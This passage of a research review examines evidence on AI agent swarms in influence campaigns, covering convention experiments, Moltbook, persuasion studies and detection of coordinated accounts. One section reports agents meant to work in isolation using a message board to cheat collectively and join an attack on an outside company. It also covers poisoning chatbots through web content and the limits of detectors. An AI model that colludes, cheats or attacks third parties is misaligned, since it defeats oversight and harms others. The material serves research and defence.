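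With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter by about round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

The groups favoured certain letters even when individual agents did not. In a version with only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 began with no significant preference. After a match they nearly always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. The bias appeared in the third round. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry grew as the agents kept meeting, so a safety test on a single agent with no history would not have detected the bias.

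The researchers then let a population settle on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or about one agent in a population of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their weaker letter with no committed agents at all. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. For AI agents, the threshold depended on the model and on which letter was already in use, so there is no reason to expect a single tipping point.

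Critics attributed these results to the models' training data and to the rules of the game, under which it is unsurprising that agents reuse a letter that worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the rules are standard in this field and that the critics overlook the collective bias and the tipping points. That seems fair, but agents could change letters without penalty and were rewarded for every match. The experiment makes it plausible that a swarm could settle on shared slang without a leader, or that pricing agents could settle on a high price. It does not show that agents can divide up the work of a campaign.

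### What IO Factory simulates

The largest of these simulations cannot test self-organisation, because coordination is part of its design. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an influence campaign in ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. In the main runs, 1,000 operator agents tried to sway 10,000 simulated civilians. A manager program sent the operators private guidance but never posted itself, and fixed rules determined what the operators could do in each phase. The team includes Schroeder and Cha, who also wrote the *Science* article on swarms.

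Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encounters a relevant post, a language model rates how persuasive it is. A formula multiplies that rating by the civilian's trust in the source and several other weights, and the result changes the score. The researchers then subtract the change in a matching run without operators.

Across 13 pairs of runs, the campaigns raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. These numbers depend heavily on the weights in the formula. Doubling the rate at which civilians change their minds would roughly double the shifts. The researchers state that the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion".

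IO Factory is more useful for testing which assumptions matter. Researchers can change how the feed works, hold everything else fixed and trace a shift in attitudes back to particular posts. For example, civilians wrote about Russia nearly three times as often as about eating insects, yet the two increases were almost equal, so counting posts is a poor way to measure opinion, at least in this model. The researchers also ran a test with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, which shows that the software can handle a large campaign but doesn't show that such a campaign would work.

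### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, let people observe agents outside the laboratory. It works like Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity.

Much of this apparent spontaneity came from people. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. People could also post directly through agents' accounts. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents.

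Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to separate agents' autonomous activity from activity prompted by humans. Moltbook's agents normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, while people can prompt them at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 means the account posts regularly, which suggests an agent on its schedule, while a result above 1 suggests human prompting. By this measure, 15.3% of accounts looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of six viral phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous account. Four accounts, which Li traces to a single operator, wrote about a third of the comments in the early data.

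The percentages are less reliable than they look. Li could classify only the 18% of accounts with at least five posts and had no confirmed examples to check the method against. The main support comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li takes as confirmation of the method. But Li explains a later surge of regular accounts by saying that they needed no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the paper's account of the shutdown. Regular timing also shows only that nobody prompted a particular post, and the owner may still have chosen its subject weeks earlier.

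When agents acted by themselves, they barely formed a society. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human networks. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that Moltbook's agents hardly ever argued, and attributes this more to their instructions than to their abilities. In a study cited by *Governance by Design* (2026), the agents succeeded at only 6.7% of cooperative tasks. *MoltGraph* (2026) found episodes of coordination, but many lasted less than a day, and a few agents accounted for much of the activity.

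*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) draws on more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the first eight months. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000, then fell by more than 90%. Attention to posts rose and faded much as it does among people, but discussions grew by adding parallel replies rather than longer chains of replies. Such patterns can arise from thousands of separate decisions, so they are not evidence of a common purpose.

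### Whether manipulation spreads between agents

Moltbook's agents were exposed to manipulation. 10a Labs classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most were in the manipulative category, which the company says its software may have overcounted. Only 1.48% of all posts were malicious, for example attempts to steal login details. Two spam campaigns used programs to post through agents' accounts, and one peaked at about 5,000 posts a minute. The study measured what agents could read, not whether they acted on it or passed it on.

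*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas spread between agents by giving one agent an idea and a drive to spread it. Some ideas passed through chains of up to ten agents. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and the more capable models tended to resist them. A brief warning in an agent's instructions gave nearly complete protection. The messages also changed as they spread. A claim of American dominance ended up as a remark about the computer systems the agents ran on, so an operator who relies on other people's agents to carry a political message might find that it loses its political content as it spreads. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

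### Agents that did organise themselves

The best evidence that agents organise themselves comes from a security test, not an influence campaign. Greenblatt (2026) summarises an investigation by two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, into about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. In July 2026, the agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company.

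*The Crowd in the Machine* (Tomer Simon, 2026) describes how one agent came to direct hundreds of others, though nobody had given it that role or told the agents to cooperate. The arrangement was fragile, since agents sometimes overwrote each other's work and some refused to join. The investigators also warn that their automated tools may have overstated the coordination.

These agents had a difficult task and could benefit from each other's help, while most agents on Moltbook had little reason to work together. That difference probably matters more than the number of agents. It favours the swarm view, since an influence operation gives its agents a shared task, but it also supports the sceptics' point that someone has to give the agents a purpose.

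### From toy networks to real platforms

Orlando and colleagues made it easy for their campaigners to find each other and an audience. Campaigners were one in five accounts, so if everyone posted equally often, a feed of 50 randomly chosen posts would include about ten of theirs. If an operator ran 1,000 accounts among a million, only about one in 20 such feeds would contain even one campaign post. The agents could still find each other by searching for their hashtag, but most real users would never see it.

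The simulated public was also unusually attentive. Its instructions described each ordinary agent as someone already discussing the campaign's topic. IntelEye found that real people mostly ignore such posts. If agents treat teammates' likes as a sign of success and nobody else responds, they may keep endorsing each other's posts, as the Spamouflage Dragon accounts did.

Neither simulation had moderators who removed accounts, and Olejnik and colleagues list moderation as future work. Bans would break up teams and force agents to replace lost partners. Accounts that send 96% of their reshares to each other would also stand out, so the behaviour that counts as success in the simulation could get a real network removed sooner. Agents might learn to hide their coordination, but these experiments did not test that.

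### The observation that would settle it

A change of plan that no person or central program ordered would be decisive evidence that agents coordinate on their own. Suppose a platform removes half of a network's accounts overnight, and by morning the remaining accounts have divided the missing accounts' audiences among themselves. If the operator's computer records showed that a person or a central program had instructed them to do this, that would support the sceptics. If the records showed that the agents had agreed on the change in messages to each other, or had adjusted to each other's posts with no new instruction, the swarm view would be right about that network.

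Investigators would also have to rule out coincidence, because copies of one model with the same instructions may independently react to the same event in the same way. A division of labour would be harder to explain as coincidence, especially if one account took over an audience while another deliberately left it alone. The OpenAI transcripts contain exchanges of roughly this kind, but nobody has published comparable records from an influence operation.

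## Whether AI personas reach people and change their minds

However well AI agents coordinate, they won't change opinions if nobody reads their posts or if the posts don't persuade readers. A campaign's total effect depends on how many people see it multiplied by its average effect on each of them. For example, an article that raises support for a policy by 3 percentage points among its 2,000 readers would add 60 supporters, while a slogan that raises support by only 0.03 points among 2 million people would add 600.

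Hardly anyone has measured both how many people a campaign reached and how much it changed their minds. Investigators can count views and followers, but they seldom know what readers thought afterwards. Experimenters can measure how much opinions change quite precisely, but they do so in volunteers who have agreed to pay attention.

### Few readers for most operations

Most of the influence content that Anthropic found in its 2026 cases drew little or no genuine engagement. The French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and had more than 250 accounts to comment on them, but Anthropic saw no sign that anything spread beyond the network. Anthropic also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so its cases probably understate how successful the operators would have been without intervention.

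OpenAI found no meaningful breakout in the Chinese campaign against American data centres. Few of the campaigns it tracks score above Category One or Two on the Breakout Scale (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

View counts can make an operation look more successful than it was. OpenAI (2025) described a Russian operation whose YouTube channel, fronted by an AI newsreader, had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, or roughly 5,100 each. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos. It had first rated the operation Category Three, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites, but later research showed that these were probably fictional.

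Some suspicious accounts get more attention. For *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, the Washington think tank CSIS studied the feeds of 19 accounts that pushed Iranian themes on the social network Bluesky in March 2026. Posts that played on Western divisions over the war with Iran averaged 470 likes and 150 reposts, and an estimated 293,666 users saw them.

These figures are hard to interpret. The researchers picked the accounts from a feed of recommended posts, which favours accounts that already have an audience. About 42% of the posts they analysed were written by other people and reposted by the 19 accounts, so a popular post by a genuine critic of the war would raise the average. The researchers also do not claim to have shown that Iran ran the accounts.

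### Borrowed audiences

The operations that clearly reached people mostly used outlets that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, Bangui. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, traced the station's founding and funding to the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary force, in 2017. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried the material. Anthropic put the operation in Category Four.

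The operator supplied the topics and the pro-Russian, anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Claude also wrote the partly political criteria the operation used to score its staff's articles, and recommended whom to keep or fire. AI made the station cheaper to run and its staff easier to control, but the station had already been on air for years.

Anthropic found the same pattern in four accounts that served Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles that appeared on the outlet's Telegram channel and the website of the news agency RIA Novosti. The articles included false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to write captions and voiceovers for live broadcasts, at least one of which aired.

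Broadcasting could bring this material a larger audience than fake accounts usually get, but the only Telegram post that Anthropic matched exactly had about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two operations that hid behind invented institutions and journalists. OpenAI named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the fake head of a supposed research centre in Latin America. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews.

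At least one school held such an event, according to a Peruvian outlet cited in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news site reported it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, higher than any it had rated before.

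AI played only a modest part in this. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and fakes made with AI were a minority of the work. They did use it to forge leaks and write scripts for fake recordings, some of which led to fact-checks and official denials in Ecuador and Bolivia. But Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the research centre's published material came from local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused.

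The Peruvian hoax worked because a school followed what looked like an official instruction. This fits the view that institutions are more exposed than voters, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone in Peru or Poland changed their opinion of Ukraine.

AI mattered more in the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines". Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors in the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of these articles, and one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two.

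The same people used the same AI tools in both halves of the Iranian operation, which makes the two halves useful to compare. The operation did better where it reached an outlet's existing readers, although Johnson notes that those articles also often drew few comments or reactions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed.

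This supports the sceptics' claim that attention is the bottleneck, but it also shows how AI can help an operator get attention. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. Better prose may therefore increase reach more than extra accounts, at least where an editor decides what appears.

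### Reach through chatbots

Propaganda with few readers of its own could also reach people through chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages, has few regular readers but publishes an enormous amount. Some researchers suspect that it mainly targets AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

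In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked ten chatbots about 15 falsehoods that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them in about a third of 450 answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported a test of four chatbots in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network, mostly on subjects where better sources were scarce. They attributed the results to these gaps, known as data voids, and disputed that the network had successfully groomed the chatbots.

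The two tests measured different things. NewsGuard included leading questions and questions a propagandist might ask, which would raise its figure. Neither test measured how often ordinary users see these claims, which depends on what they ask.

The Talarico video shows how quickly a false claim can reach chatbots. More than 850,000 people viewed it on X in its first day, before the platform suspended the account that posted it. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, NewsGuard found, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Training a model takes far longer than a day, so the tools almost certainly picked up the claim through live web search. If so, an operator can get chatbots to repeat propaganda without getting it into their training data, and developers could reduce the problem by having chatbots warn users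 when a new claim is poorly sourced.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article, argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. That seems too strong, because NewsGuard got the false answers by asking whether Talarico had been accused of abuse, and a voter who asks that has probably heard the rumour already. The chatbots may have done more to make the claim believable than to spread it. It is also unclear whether the Russian group behind the video was targeting chatbots.

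### What one persuasive partner can do

Once someone is paying attention, AI can be very persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), the largest study, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. Across the conditions tested, the models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

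GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.94 points more in conversation than with a 200-word message, a 41% larger effect. This implies a shift of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. This weakens the idea that detailed profiles of voters will make AI much more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion, however, raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that was far more expensive to run. The operator of a swarm would therefore not need the best models, or permission from the companies that make them.

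Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in their country (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*). In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

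Americans' views may have shifted less because most had already made up their minds about Trump. These shifts are still larger than researchers typically find for video advertisements. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and a fake persona would hide that. People might be less guarded with a persona they took for an ordinary voter, or they might ignore a stranger who wanted to talk about politics.

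### When the AI has to pass for a person

The newest experiments compare AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three of its four studies again measured shifts in political opinion on a 100-point scale, this time against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

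| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 staff of a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
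| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants found the limited AI more human but thought its arguments were weaker.

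The operator of a fake persona therefore faces a trade-off. A persona that answers every comment immediately with 300 words of facts will persuade better but look like a machine, while one that writes like a person loses its advantage over a very good human debater. An operator could still run thousands of personas that argue about as well as that debater, but the benefit would come from their numbers and low cost rather than from superhuman persuasiveness.

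False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were also bad at telling when a partner was making things up. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied.

But the effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

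A fourth study measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. AI can evidently change what people do as well as what they think, but an operator who wanted votes would have to reach people shortly before the election or contact them repeatedly.

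### Hidden personas on a real forum

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closest to testing covert AI personas outside the laboratory. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion for others to argue against and publicly credit any comment that changes their view. Some accounts posed as people with painful experiences, including a rape survivor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their accounts' comments earned credit three to six times as often as those of ordinary users.

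Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish, so their results are hard to check. Their comparison of AI and human commenters was also weak, because they did not randomly assign posts to the two groups and ordinary users may have put little effort into many of their comments.

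The forum's users had asked strangers to change their minds and promised to read the replies. If the figures are right, the experiment suggests that hidden personas can persuade people who want an argument, but it provides little evidence of how they would get the attention of people who don't.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using OpenAI's models in September 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the articles from after the change about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

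In this case AI increased the supply without reducing the effect on each reader. But the researchers showed participants the articles, so the experiment did not measure whether the extra articles brought the site more readers. The sceptics would expect them to bring few.

### Many voices or one good one

The large studies all tested one persuader at a time, whereas the swarm argument depends on many. If one agent could persuade someone as well as a hundred could, synthetic consensus would add nothing, and an operator would have little reason to build a swarm except to contact more people.

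*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song et al., 2024) reports a fairly direct test of this. Participants discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several, while the content of the conversation stayed the same. People who faced several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' view. The number of apparent speakers mattered even though the arguments did not change, as the swarm argument assumes.

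However, the participants knew they were talking to AI agents and could not scroll past them. Dash and colleagues tested a feed of reworded posts, which is closer to ordinary social media, and found little effect. Lee and Lee found that even in live group chats, agents that seem coordinated can put people off.

Extra voices may help persuade people who are already in a conversation but do little to people who are skimming, which would explain all these results. If so, a swarm would have to draw people into group discussions, and much of its advantage in volume would be wasted on those who only glance at its posts. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in topics, participants and measures.

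It is also unclear how best to divide a fixed number of messages among personas. A single conversation partner who makes 37 claims in 15 minutes can answer each objection as it comes up. Twenty personas who each make two claims would look like a crowd, but a reader might see only three of them. The impression of a crowd would have to be persuasive enough to make up for the arguments the reader missed.

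### Multiplying the two

Suppose a campaign's agents contact a million people and 1% of them stay for a full conversation, which may be an overestimate. If those 10,000 people respond like the participants in the 2026 study, their opinions would move by an average of 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points in the long run. Averaged over all million people, the shift would be 0.129 points at first and 0.019 points in the long run.

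A short post that all one million people saw would have a larger lasting effect if it moved them by just 0.02 points. In this example, raising the share of people who talk to the AI from 1% to 2% would have the same effect as doubling the AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also expect exposure to matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence, because exposure varies far more between pieces of content.

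A voter can become more supportive of a candidate without changing her vote. If her support rises from 20 to 30 points, she will probably still vote against him, while a voter who moves from 49 to 51 might switch. An average shift of 0.1 points could therefore affect a very close race if it occurred among undecided voters, but it would make no difference in almost all other cases.

There is more reason to worry about AI personas when the audience is small and the operator knows who is in it. The Iranian exile network impersonated an activist and held conversations with his contacts, who already trusted him and had good reason to reply. Local councils, party branches and diaspora groups may be exposed in the same way, although nobody has measured the effect of AI personas on them.

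### A field experiment on voices and reach

To settle the question, an experiment would have to measure both whether AI personas reach people and whether they change those same people's minds, on a working platform, over months. It would also need the participants' consent, which the Reddit experiment lacked. A platform could ask volunteers to join a long study in which some of the accounts they meet might be run by AI, without telling them which accounts or what subject those accounts would discuss. The researchers would choose a harmless topic, such as whether a town should change its recycling rules, allow the accounts to make only true claims, and explain everything to the volunteers at the end.

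They would then randomly assign whole online communities, since members influence each other, to one of three conditions:

- No artificial accounts.
- One AI persona that posts and answers replies.
- Twenty AI personas that together post exactly as much as the single one.

Participants would choose whether to read the personas' posts. The platform would record who saw the posts, who followed the personas and who replied. Before the study, just after it and six months later, researchers would ask participants what they thought about the subject and how many of their neighbours they believed agreed. The researchers could also count how many people signed a real petition on the subject.

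The main obstacle to a trial is the number of people it would need. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16σ²/δ² people for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ points, where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. If σ is 25 points, detecting a one-point shift takes about 10,000 people per group, and detecting a shift of 0.1 points takes about a million. Assigning whole communities rather than individuals to groups would raise both numbers. Only a large platform could run the larger trial, and a smaller one that found nothing could still have missed a shift large enough to decide a very close vote.

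The comparison between one persona and twenty matters most. If the twenty changed more minds with the same number of posts, and the people they persuaded also overestimated how many neighbours agreed, that would be the first real evidence that synthetic consensus works. If both conditions produced the same small shift, a swarm would be mainly a way to contact more people. If hardly anyone followed or answered any of the personas, the sceptics would be right that reach is the main obstacle, at least for strangers who offer only an opinion.

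## Whether coordinated agents can be detected

An operation can quickly lose the audience it has built if a platform finds its accounts. People who warn about swarms expect the agents to be hard to detect because each can write its own posts and respond to its own readers. Platforms say they detect networks by how the accounts behave, regardless of what they write.

*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out that examining accounts one at a time can hide coordination. An account that shares an obscure link about Syria is not odd by itself, but if fifty accounts share the same ten obscure links, someone may be directing them. Researchers therefore compare accounts with each other.

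### The similarity network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out the standard method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that genuine users act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. The method has five steps:

1. List what each account did, such as the links it shared, the posts it reposted and the times at which it was active. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
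2. Give rare actions more weight than common ones.
3. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the improbably similar pairs, for example the top 0.5% or 1%.
5. Read off the clusters, meaning groups of accounts that the remaining pairs connect, and inspect them by hand.

The third step usually uses cosine similarity. Each account becomes a list of numbers, with one entry for every link that anyone shared. Multiplying two accounts' lists entry by entry and adding the results gives their overlap. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and dividing the overlap by both lists' lengths gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

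Suppose two accounts each shared four links, three of them in common. If each link counts as 1, the overlap is 3 and each account's vector has length √4 = 2, so their cosine similarity is 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75.

Weighting can change this result a lot. A link's weight is often the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of accounts to the number that shared the link. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 1,000 of them shared gets a weight of 1 (using base 10), and a link that only ten shared gets a weight of 3. If the three links that both accounts shared are rare and each account's fourth link is popular, the similarity rises to 27/28, or 0.96. If the reverse is true, it falls to 3/12, or 0.25.

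Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to reposts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria, and found one cluster that promoted the group and another that attacked it. They also found that coordinated accounts are often not automated. In two of the three datasets where they could check, bot-detection software rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like.

*Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey, reports that comparing several kinds of behaviour gives much higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the flagged accounts are really coordinated. But Elmas and colleagues compared accounts in five ways and found no pair that matched in more than one, perhaps partly because their strict cut-off kept only about one pair in 100,000.

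### What varied text hides and what remains

Language models mainly weaken detection methods that compare the content of posts, because they can easily reword a claim so that two posts making it share hardly any words. Software that judges whether a single post is AI-written has not made up for this. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) reports that such software failed on the fox8 accounts, which promoted cryptocurrency scams. The accounts did, however, stand out as a dense cluster that replied to and reposted one another.

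Running a network leaves other traces, whatever the accounts write. Someone has to obtain the accounts, host any websites and run the software, which leaves registration dates and records of servers and logins. A campaign about current events has to post while people still care about them. The accounts also have to promote the client's cause at some point, since that is what the client pays for.

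A shared aim is probably the hardest of these traces to remove, but it is the weakest evidence, because genuine supporters share aims too. Shared servers are much stronger evidence, but outsiders can see only some of them.

### How Anthropic exposed the 70-website network

The French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites shows how these traces can together reveal coordination. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms. They had no common political line, and the operators sometimes had Claude rewrite one source story with opposite slants for different audiences. A search for one repeated opinion would therefore have missed much of the network.

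On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had adapted the tone to each region, and many X accounts spread the links. Anthropic took this as a sign of coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

Timing alone would have been weak evidence, because newspapers that use the same news agency also publish near-identical stories within minutes. The infrastructure was stronger evidence. The operators had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites shared hosting behind a single deployment, which let the investigators connect them to one operator account. Most of the more than 250 X accounts that commented on the articles were created in June and July 2025, and many had AI-generated profile photos.

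Anthropic traced the network to the agency, LKM Company, but could not confirm who its customers were. The sites had published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo. These typically supported the country's government, so a customer may have had a stake in the conflict, but Anthropic found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

Anthropic had two advantages over most investigators. It was already looking into influence operations in the region, and it could read the prompts, which all specified the same output format and exact article lengths. Outsiders could have seen the burst of articles only by comparing dozens of sites in many languages.

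### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure how much a detector misses only if they know which accounts are fake, and the simplest way is to create the fake accounts themselves. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *BotSim*, an early test that mixed 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o mini with 1,907 real Reddit accounts. The fake accounts existed only in the dataset.

One detector that relied on text classified 50.8% of the accounts correctly, compared with the 65.6% that would have been correct if every account had been labelled human. Detectors that used account statistics, such as posting frequency, reached 71% to 78%. A method that also analysed who replied to whom did best, at 89.9%, but it had scored 98.5% on a 2015 dataset of older bots.

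Even the 89.9% is probably too high. The human posts came from an archive, so no human in the dataset replied to a bot, and software could learn to recognise bots by the lack of human replies. When the researchers reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, accuracy fell at first.

In *TeleTwin* (October 2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a more demanding test, which looks for coordination rather than single bots. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, then added campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels. A language model wrote the invented channels' posts, which mixed ordinary news with a fictional claim.

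The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector compared | Score when the campaign left this trace | Score when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No better than guessing |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

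A fourth detector compared the meaning of posts, so it could match a Russian post with its English translation. It scored 1.00 on every campaign that repeated its claim often, even when each channel used its own words, so varied wording alone did not hide these campaigns.

The detector did much worse on two quieter campaigns, despite scoring 0.94 and 0.87. On average, its list of the ten most suspicious channels contained one campaign channel for the first campaign and 0.3 for the second. Even a score of 0.94 means that about 6% of the real channels, or 12 out of 195, rank above a typical campaign channel, which is enough to fill the list.

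To catch 80% of the channels in the second campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. It flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that collect open-source reports on the war, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. It flagged channels because they relay the same sources and therefore resemble each other, not because of their politics. A platform that acted on its results would still have punished some political communities far more than others.

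Antonakaki and Ioannidis also put campaigns into a simulated Telegram in which AI agents ran 100 channels modelled on real ones. Every detector failed there, and the one that compared meaning scored only 0.57 to 0.61. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as the real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out. Some simulated channels also repeated a campaign's claim, and the meaning-based detector then flagged several of them as members of the campaign.

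Some of this failure is an artefact of simulation. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026) similarly found that simulated bots differ from both real bots and people in their language and connections. But if many ordinary users let a few popular models write their posts, real platforms could begin to resemble the simulated one.

### Networks that nobody caught

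Meta is more optimistic, concluding in its August 2026 report that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations". All the networks in the report used some generative AI, but Meta still found them through their behaviour, technical indicators and analysis of their connections. But it expects that defenders' advantage will probably not last indefinitely.

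This shows that behavioural detection catches some networks that use AI, but it doesn't show what share. If Meta removed ten networks, its report would be the same whether 12 or 200 had existed. The networks Meta caught may also have been the least careful.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that researchers often test detectors on accounts that platforms have removed, which favours detectors that find the kinds of accounts platforms already find. For this reason, Ichikawa and colleagues warn that X's suspension of nearly all the accounts they identified does not measure their method's accuracy.

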